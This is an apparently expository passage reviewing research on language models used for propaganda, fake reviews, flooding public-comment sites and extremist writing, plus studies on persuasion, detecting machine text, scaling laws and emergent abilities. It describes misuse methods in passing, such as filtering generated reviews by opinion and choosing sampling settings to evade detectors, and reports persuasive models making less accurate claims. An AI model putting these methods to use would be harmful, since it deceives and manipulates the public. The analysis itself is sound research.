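An average over 100 articles is much better evidence than one unicorn story. But the gain was only 0.23 points on a scale with a range of two, and the standard of comparison was low, because much existing propaganda is badly written. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, a question that Zellers and colleagues acknowledge emphasizes style. Someone can find an article on vaccines professionally written without believing it. GROVER's articles also matched their headlines slightly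 less closely than the human propaganda did, scoring 2.64 for consistency against 2.85. The experiment supports the claim that GROVER could imitate the look of respectable news, but it doesn't show whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

Fake reviews are an easier test for a model because they are short and nobody expects them to contain checkable facts. David Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the 124 million parameter GPT-2 to write reviews in the style of Amazon and of Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. In the attack they imagined, someone copies a real review from the target site that expresses the desired opinion, the model generates many more like it, and a second program discards those with the wrong opinion. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary, the generated reviews were coherent and convinced human readers. OpenAI had released this version of GPT-2, the smallest,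 on the first day, so holding back the larger ones did not prevent this use. Machines spotted the fakes more easily than people did, and the best detector, based on GROVER, reached 97 percent accuracy on the Amazon reviews.

These readers judged whether a review seemed genuine, but a shopper might believe a review and still ignore it. Measuring the financial damage would require placing fake reviews in a shop, or a realistic copy of one, and seeing what people bought. Without that step, the study supports a claim about deception, but any financial harm has to be inferred.

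Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested machine-written text on a US government website that was collecting public comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how he fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the comments. Over four days in October 2019, his program submitted 1,001 comments, more than half of the 1,810 that the site received. Weiss then withdrew them so that they would not affect the decision.

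He also asked 108 people on Mechanical Turk to tell his comments from human ones. Even after practicing on more obvious fakes, they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. This is the best evidence from 2019 that a small operator could mass-produce passable text, because it does not rest on one lucky output. But the task suited the model, since comments are short, many real ones repeat the same few arguments, and an official may expect some to be clumsy. Weiss showed that a program could fill a consultation with plausible comments, but he did not test whether they would have changed the government's decision. That risk would be lower at an agency that weighs the arguments than at one that counts the comments on each side.

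### Extremist writing

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute studied whether GPT-2 could produce propaganda for particular extremist movements. Their report, which Solaiman and colleagues reprint, describes fine-tuning four copies of GPT-2, each on a different set of texts: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist texts, and Marxist-Leninist texts. They worried that a movement could use such a model to introduce recruits to its ideas, or to signal to existing members by inserting extreme passages into ordinary conversations.

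The researchers generated about 50 outputs from each model, all starting from the same neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. They used the last sentence of each output as the prompt for the next, then joined four outputs into one longer text. They also produced several dozen texts without any prompt. The outputs mostly kept to the ideology of their source. One exception, from the white supremacist model, contained several lines arguing against positions that the movement holds, perhaps because one of the manifestos had set out its opponents' arguments in order to attack them.

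Ideology is hard to measure, so the researchers used indirect measures. They listed the terms most distinctive of each model's output and used a statistical program to sort the outputs into four topics by the words they contained. The distinctive terms matched the source writings, and the topics largely matched the four ideologies. A second sorting method separated three of the ideologies clearly, but the white supremacist texts less clearly. These tests show that fine-tuning changed what the models wrote about, but not that the texts would recruit anyone. A model that stitched together phrases from its sources could also pass them.

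Solaiman and colleagues credit Middlebury with confirming that fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text seem more human. Middlebury's report listed its survey of experts and ordinary readers as future work, so this claim needs caution. The marginal risk is also unclear, because a sympathizer can already copy and paste the movements' writings for free. A fine-tuned model could add variety, which might get more posts past a platform's filters for repeated text, and could respond to whatever people are discussing that day.

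Middlebury's detection test gives some support to that worry. The researchers ran a small sample of outputs through GROVER's online detector, which had not been trained on text from these models. It did far worse on the fine-tuned models than on ordinary GPT-2, labeling only a small percentage of their texts as machine-written. But it almost never flagged human-written text by mistake. The researchers saw some value in this, because even one or two percent of flagged posts from a single group of accounts would then be grounds for suspicion.

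Whether this works depends on how rarely the detector flags human posts by mistake. Suppose it flags 2 percent of machine-written posts and 0.1 percent of human ones. A group of accounts that has published 1,000 machine-written posts will produce about 20 flags, while the same number of human posts would produce about one. But if the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human posts, they would produce about 10, and a platform that suspended accounts on that basis would soon suspend innocent people. Both error rates count as "near-100 percent" accuracy on human text, and a small sample is not enough to distinguish them. The method is also of little use against a single chosen article, which the detector has only a 1-in-50 chance of flagging.

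McGuffie and Newhouse found that GPT-3 removed much of the work of fine-tuning, which takes some skill and a collection of suitable texts. For *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), they used OpenAI's API and put a few examples of the desired writing into the prompt. The model then imitated extremist manifestos and forum discussions and answered questions as a believer in a conspiracy theory might. With GPT-2, they had needed fine-tuning. Their published examples again show what is possible, and were not tested on readers. But the comparison with GPT-2 also shows that people with less skill could now get comparable text, as long as OpenAI gave them access.

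### Changing readers' opinions

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, 2021), a Georgetown University study, came closest to measuring how propaganda from a language model affects its audience. Musser, who later wrote the cost analysis, was on the team. The researchers tested GPT-3 on six tasks a disinformation campaign might involve, including writing many short posts on one theme, rewriting news stories with a slant, and composing messages aimed at particular political or religious groups. People wrote the prompts and chose among the outputs, as the researchers expected a propagandist would.

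In the test of persuasion, some survey participants read five short messages from GPT-3 about US sanctions on China. Opposition to sanctions was twice as common among people who had read messages against them as among people who had read none. Neither the trust ratings for GROVER nor Weiss's guessing test had measured an effect on stated opinion.

People had selected the messages, so the result applies to a propagandist with an editor and is weak evidence about a program that posts unattended. Many respondents probably had no firm view on sanctions policy beforehand, and the opinions they gave right after reading may not have lasted a week. The comparison was also between five machine-written messages and none, so it doesn't show how much the model adds over a human writer. A competent human writer might have changed opinions just as much, in which case GPT-3's contribution would again be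 to lower the cost of the campaign.

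## Whether larger models write more convincing text

OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 on the assumption that larger versions would write more convincing text. Testing this requires a fair sample of outputs from models that differ in little besides size. The four versions of GPT-2 suited such a test well because OpenAI had trained them all on the same web pages.

### The Cornell surveys

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) describes three experiments on readers, two of which compared models of different sizes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University paid for the research. Miles Brundage worked for OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the models.

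Between July and September 2019, researchers had three sizes of GPT-2 continue the opening of a New York Times article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They picked the most convincing continuations by hand. According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers found the stories from the 355 million parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time. They found those from the 774 million and 1.5 billion parameter models credible about 75 percent of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. One story from the 774 million parameter model scored higher than the real article and every story from the largest model.

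This comparison is rough. The *Appendix* (2020) to the paper shows that readers saw only three stories from the 355 million parameter model and four from each of the others, so one unusually convincing story could noticeably raise a model's score. The team surveyed readers of each model's stories in a different month. For half of the largest model's stories, the team also gave it a shorter piece of the real article than the 355 million parameter model got, which may have narrowed the gap between them.

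Picking stories by hand did not remove all the bad text either. The researchers say they screened out errors such as a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist and a claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, but both errors appear in the stories that the appendix says readers were shown. A third story quotes an ambassador on "legitimate game-show celebrations". If about two thirds of readers called such stories credible, many were probably skimming.

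In October the team ran a second comparison without picking stories by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the same article. A short program then removed advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished endings. About 200 people per model each read a different story, chosen at random, and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total from a range of 3 to 12 to a range of 1 to 10.

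| Parameters | Mean credibility (1 to 10) | Equivalent average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 2.97 |

A rating of 3 meant "somewhat", so on average readers found even the largest model's stories just short of somewhat believable, accurate and clear. Each step up the table roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. Only the first gain was statistically significant.

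The two larger models may still differ in how convincing their text is, even though the difference was not statistically significant. If readers' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure), the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true gain could be zero or nearly as large as the gain from the previous increase in size. A test that compares the whole spread of scores also showed no significant difference between the two models (p = 0.956). For the 355 million parameter model, the same test gives a gap too large to reconcile easily with a difference of 0.65 in the means, so the means are probably the better guide.

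Solaiman and colleagues suggest why the differences were small. Accuracy varied more with model size than believability and clarity did, but readers cared more about believability and often explained errors away. One reader of a story from the smallest of the three models thought it sounded like something Donald Trump would let happen. Another objected that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. None of the comments suggested that a machine had written the text. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* adds that people could point out factual and grammatical errors and still conclude that a story was authentic. The larger models therefore improved most in accuracy, which mattered little to these readers. It might have mattered more to editors or fact-checkers.

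OpenAI cited the survey's mean scores when it released the largest model in November. It wrote that the gain in credibility over the 774 million parameter model "seems low" and that this made it more inclined to release. The 774 million parameter model was a fair baseline for marginal risk because it was already public, but the total gain since the 355 million parameter model was 0.84 points. The survey covered only one news story, so it could not show whether the largest model was better at phishing, or more convincing after fine-tuning on propaganda.

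### Recognizing machine-written text

A text can be credible and still be easy to identify as machine-written, particularly for a program. OpenAI's simplest detector looked at how often words and pairs of words appeared in a text and learned which were typical of GPT-2. The researchers tested it on an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time. Solaiman and colleagues report its accuracy for the smallest and largest models under two sampling rules:

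| How the model picks each token | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From the full list | 88% | 74% |
| From the 40 most likely | 97% | 93% |

Under both sampling rules, the detector made about twice as many errors on the largest model as on the smallest. But for the largest model, switching the sampling rule changed the detector's accuracy by 19 points, more than the 14-point gap between the smallest and largest models in the first row. Anyone who has the weights can choose the rule. A propagandist who sampled from the full list with the 124 million parameter model would have been harder to catch than one who sampled from the top 40 with the 1.5 billion parameter model.

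OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyze text rather than write it. The detector recognized text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy, which OpenAI considered too low for it to be used alone. Accuracy was lower on short texts and passed 90 percent only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

Such a detector's accuracy depends heavily on its training text. A version trained on the 124 million parameter model's text, sampled from the full list, was 99 percent accurate on that model and 85 percent accurate on the largest. When the largest model sampled from the top 40 instead, this detector did no better than guessing. A version trained on nucleus samples from the largest model was 94 to 97 percent accurate for every model size and sampling rule tested. This weakens one argument for staged release,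 that studying a small model prepares defenders for the large one. To detect the large model's output, defenders needed samples of its text, although OpenAI could supply those without releasing the weights, and did so in May.

Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Daphne Ippolito and others in which readers found top-k text harder to identify as machine-written than text from nucleus sampling or the full list of possible words, whereas software identifies top-k text more easily. This is probably because restricting the choice of words removes the odd ones that a reader would notice, but makes the model overuse common words, which a program can detect by counting. A propagandist who wants to fool readers may therefore need different settings of the same model from one who wants to get past a platform's software.

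Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested a much wider range of model sizes in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They trained eight models on the same amount of text and had each write articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 real news items. Around 80 people per model then judged whether a human or a machine had written each article. For comparison, people also judged deliberately bad machine text, and they were right 86 percent of the time.

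| Parameters | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion | 52% |

This is good evidence that size makes generated news harder to recognize, but accuracy did not fall with every increase in size. People identified the 760 million parameter model's articles more easily than those of the model half its size. Between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a 19-fold increase, accuracy barely changed. The test also becomes uninformative near 50 percent, because readers are then guessing and a better model would get the same score. The result for the largest model therefore doesn't show whether further growth would matter.

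### Changing readers' opinions

People may believe that a news story is genuine and still not change their opinions. Kreps and colleagues found that reading GPT-2's stories did little to change people's views on policy. In their experiment on immigration, Republicans strongly supported a border wall and Democrats opposed it regardless of how credible the story was. An argument can also persuade a reader who knows that a machine wrote it.

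A malicious user's plan determines which of these he needs. A phishing email has to be credible only until the recipient clicks. Thousands of fake comments on a government website may only need to escape detection. Political propaganda usually has to change what people think or do, so the Cornell averages are weak evidence about it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether bigger models are more persuasive, reported in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*. They had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues and surveyed 25,982 American adults. Before giving an opinion, some participants read a message from a model, some read one by a human, and a control group read nothing. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers fine-tuned all the open-weight models on the same examples of following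 instructions.

A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated gain from increasing the parameters from N₁ to N₂ was

gain = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the parameters adds about 0.9 points, and multiplying them by ten adds 2.9. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore buys as much persuasion as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, although the second step takes a hundred times as many additional parameters. This is what the researchers mean by sharply diminishing returns.

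The formula itself has no ceiling, and 2.9 points is half of the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues base their case for a ceiling on an analysis they had not planned in advance. They scored the messages for whether the text was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. Message length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from size. But larger models might improve in other ways that this score does not measure.

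The direct comparisons are more consistent with a ceiling on persuasiveness than the formula is. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models available. The researchers did not know the size of either and assumed 300 billion parameters each. At that size, the formula predicts a gap of 4.7 points. Either Qwen did better than its size suggests, or the comparison was too noisy to reveal the gap. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

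If larger models are more persuasive mainly because fewer of their messages are incoherent or off topic, a propagandist can get much of the same benefit from a smaller model by checking every message and discarding the ones that are.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

Models that hold conversations may gain more from size, because they have to understand and answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, so the ceiling in the 2024 study may not apply to chatbots.

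This time the researchers measured scale by training compute. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13), and a hundredfold increase with an extra 3.19 (the researchers' figure, from unrounded numbers). A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 moved opinions by 8.62 points. On this estimate, a model trained with a hundred times as much compute would move them by about 11.8 points. Doubling the original 8.62 points through compute alone would take roughly 260,000 times as much, if the trend held that far.

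A newer version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.76 points. The researchers believed that the two versions were equal in scale and differed only in post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. Post-training had therefore increased persuasive power by about as much as the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which the researchers thought were considerably larger.

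The effect of scale was clearest among open-weight models that Hackenburg and colleagues had given identical post-training, where persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in scale. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated increase was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size is thus a fair guide to persuasiveness when everything else is equal, but it was a poor one among the finished products that people use.

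Training specifically for persuasion also made small models more persuasive. The researchers built a second program that predicted how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, proposed at least 12 replies and the program chose one. This raised Llama's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, so that it matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. The researchers concluded that people with limited computing resources could do the same. Those people would still need a good program to choose the replies, and the researchers made theirs by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a large model, on more than 56,000 conversations.

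Telling a model to use facts and evidence, which required no training, made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Models that made more factual claims persuaded more people, but their claims were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A developer who tested it with only a basic instruction would have underestimated its persuasiveness and overestimated its accuracy.

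### Comparisons with skilled people

The 2021 persuasion test of GPT-3 compared machine-written messages with no messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder baseline of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They and several leading AI models then tried to persuade members of the public in typed conversations. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

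The models' advantage came largely from speed and volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, coached debaters did as well as the models. A small model can also write quickly, so this advantage might not require a very large one. But the experiment did not include small models, and a fast model must still write something relevant.

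In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 increased charity donations, relative to a control group, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus, which is far less than a person's savings. The effects also faded. Among people resurveyed 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

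The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If that also holds for conversations, a reliable detector would help platforms find and remove fake accounts, but using it to warn readers would do less to protect them.

### What an average can hide

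The mean scores in the Cornell survey give little information about each model's best stories, which are the ones a selective propagandist would use. The Cornell team noticed that 38 of about 200 readers gave the 1.5 billion parameter model's stories a 9 or a 10, compared with 28 for the 774 million parameter model. Solaiman and colleagues took this as a sign that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. But in samples of this size, a gap of ten readers could easily be due to chance. Each story also had only one reader, so a high score might reflect a credulous reader instead of a good story. Finding the best stories would require several people to read each one.

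In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 data, after accounting for model size and issue, persuasiveness had a standard deviation of 3.42 points between individual messages but only 0.98 between models. If messages' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 5.3 points more persuasive. By the study's formula, a hundredfold increase in parameters adds 5.8 points. A campaign that could test its messages and keep the best one might therefore gain nearly as much as it would from a model a hundred times larger. It would need to survey many people to identify that message reliably, which a political party or a government can afford but a lone spammer probably cannot.

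Averages also combine people who respond very differently. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of those who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. For some kinds of misuse, the people who matter are much rarer. If an extremist recruiter needs to reach the one reader in a thousand who is ready to act, a survey of 200 people has an 82 percent chance of including no such reader. Even the 25,982 participants in the 2024 study would include only about 26, roughly one for each model.

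## Why size is a weak measure of what a model can do

In the 2025 persuasion experiments, scale predicted results well among models with identical post-training but poorly among finished products. Much the same is true of language models' other abilities. When a developer trains a family of models on the same text, the larger ones reliably predict text better. When models come from different developers and years, one can outperform another four times its size. Whether size ranks models by danger, as OpenAI's second premise claims, therefore depends on which models are compared.

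### How prediction error falls with size

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss. At each position in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent for the right token. The loss can't reach zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

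Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models to find out how the loss depends on size and data. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and saw between 5 and 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they describe the results with a formula, usually called a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

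Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from their training runs.

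Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the data badly. They work at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, and they recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and their paper had rounded the results too much. The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

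Doubling a model's parameters removes about 21 percent of the size penalty, and doubling its training text removes about 22 percent of the data penalty. Within a family such as GPT-2, each larger model should therefore have a lower loss than the one before, which is the argument for judging models by size. But adding parameters alone does not reduce the data penalty, so the gains shrink towards a floor that depends on the text.

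Developers had largely overlooked that floor. Most of the largest models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

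The corrected formula shows why the smaller model should win:

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters) | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031, but its additional training text lowers the loss by 0.057. Doubling Gopher's parameters on the same text would have doubled the training compute and lowered the loss by only 0.011.

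Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 subjects and did worse in four. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of text prediction, because Chinchilla's training data was four times as large as Gopher's and might have included more of the test passages.

The exam score rose by 7.6 points even though the loss fell only from 2.000 to 1.974, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to 13.9 percent. The model with the lower loss also scored higher, but nobody could have predicted the exam results from the loss alone.

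### Parameters and training compute

A common rule for estimating the compute of a training run is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's training compute.

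| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |

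Llama 3 8B ranks last by parameters but second by compute. The corrected formula gives it almost the same loss as GPT-3 (2.02 versus 2.01). This comparison is rough because the models were trained on different texts, and Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens are far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is optimal only in that sense, and that developers often deliberately go far above it to get a small model that is cheap to run. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3 8B writes the same message with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's arithmetic. To someone who wants to send a million messages, that saving may matter more than a slightly lower loss. A low parameter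 count can therefore mean that a developer spent heavily to make a capable model cheap to run, which could let more people misuse it.

Mixture-of-experts models use little compute for their number of parameters. Such a model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few experts for each token. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for any one token, training and running it takes about as much compute as an ordinary 10 billion parameter model. Google's mixture-of-experts model GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as MT-NLG, but used relatively little compute. Neither the total number of parameters nor the number used per token measures how capable such a model is. Extra experts help, but Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that they help less as the model grows.

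### What training compute leaves out

Training compute measures size better than parameters or text alone because it accounts for both, but it treats every token of text alike. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which Google's LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and GPT-3 did little better than chance. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later model PaLM did better than chance on all 14, though its training used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3's. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better data, with more program code and more languages, and from design changes such as splitting numbers into digits. They could not say how much each contributed, because retraining the model for each difference would have been too expensive.

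Distillation improves a small model by training it on the output of a large one. The large "teacher" produces text, or its probabilities for every possible next token, and the small "student" learns to imitate this output, which can be cleaner and more informative than ordinary web pages. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Training the student takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, some 17 times as much, and training the teacher would usually have taken more still. Counting only the student's training run would therefore miss nearly all of the compute behind its abilities.

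Fine-tuning and other post-training use little additional compute but sometimes greatly improve what a model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite estimates in *Training Compute Thresholds* that these methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main training run, and 14 percent in the largest typical case they knew of. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that models with similar training compute differ widely in capability after post-training.

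The model size at which post-training helps has also fallen as researchers learned how to do it. A Google team first found that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and clearly helped only at 68 billion. Another team soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion. OpenAI then used human ratings to train a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, and according to Wei and colleagues, people rated its answers above those of much larger models. That version had slightly fewer parameters than the GPT-2 model OpenAI withheld in 2019.

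Developers no longer always train newer models with more compute, either. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. A rule that ranked models' danger by training compute would have rated GPT-5 as the safer of the two, even though it is more capable.

Tools can also extend what a model can do without changing its parameters. A model with a calculator only has to enter the right calculation, and a model with a search engine can look up facts it hasn't memorized. Hoffmann and colleagues mention research in which letting a model retrieve passages from a large collection of text in effect increased its number of training tokens about tenfold. A developer who tests a model without tools may therefore underestimate what a user can do after connecting it to a database or a program that executes code.

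Users can also use more computation on each answer, for example by having the model write out intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, this began to help with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Without such steps, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters before it could add four- and five-digit numbers. But the benefit often depends on the model. On math word problems, prompting models to show their steps helped only above roughly 10^23 FLOP of training compute, so at that time it widened the gap between large and small models.

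Another way is to generate many answers and keep one that works. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). On programming problems, the chance that at least one answer was right rose predictably with the number of tries, and models with more training compute gained more from additional tries. But small models need less computation per answer, so twenty answers from an 8 billion parameter model take about as much arithmetic as one answer of the same length from a 160 billion parameter model. Generating many answers works best when a program can check them automatically, as with computer code, whereas a swindler cannot as easily check which of twenty emails will fool the recipient.

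Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in data, design and training method, lowers the compute needed for a given ability. The step from Gopher to Chinchilla was large. By the corrected formula, a developer who kept to 300 billion tokens would have needed a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss, and so about eight times the compute. Heim and Koessler expect such progress to be mostly gradual, but it accumulates. If the compute needed for an ability halved every year, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in a little over three years. Any fixed number of parameters or FLOP would then correspond to a more capable model each year.

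### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

OpenAI's staged release assumed that experience with a small model gives some warning about a larger one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory Anthropic, questions this. It argues that specific abilities can appear abruptly even though the loss falls predictably, much as a day's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13 billion parameter version was right 8 percent of the time, and the 175 billion parameter version 80 percent. A researcher who had only the small models would have had little reason to expect 80 percent from the largest.

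Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Their list includes arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. One of their cases shows how easily experts could misjudge the trend. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The GPT-3 researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. But PaLM later managed the task with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

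Harmful abilities might appear in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues add that a developer may not know about an ability until someone asks for it. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3, turned out to let players discuss any subject they liked, because the fine-tuned model still had GPT-3's general abilities.

The main reply is that the scoring creates the jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models improve smoothly and that all-or-nothing marking hides the early progress. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the parameters N increase:

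loss per token = (N / c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N / c)^α), which also rises smoothly. If an answer counts only when all of its k tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is this chance raised to the power k. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well.

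| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model whose accuracy on each token rises from 80 to 99 percent goes from almost never getting a 20-token answer right to usually getting it right. Small tests exaggerate this jump. If a model gets one sum in 1,000 right, it will score zero on a 100-sum test about 90 percent of the time.

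Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two kinds of arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of right answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the original scoring but used many more problems, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the correct multiple-choice option highest.

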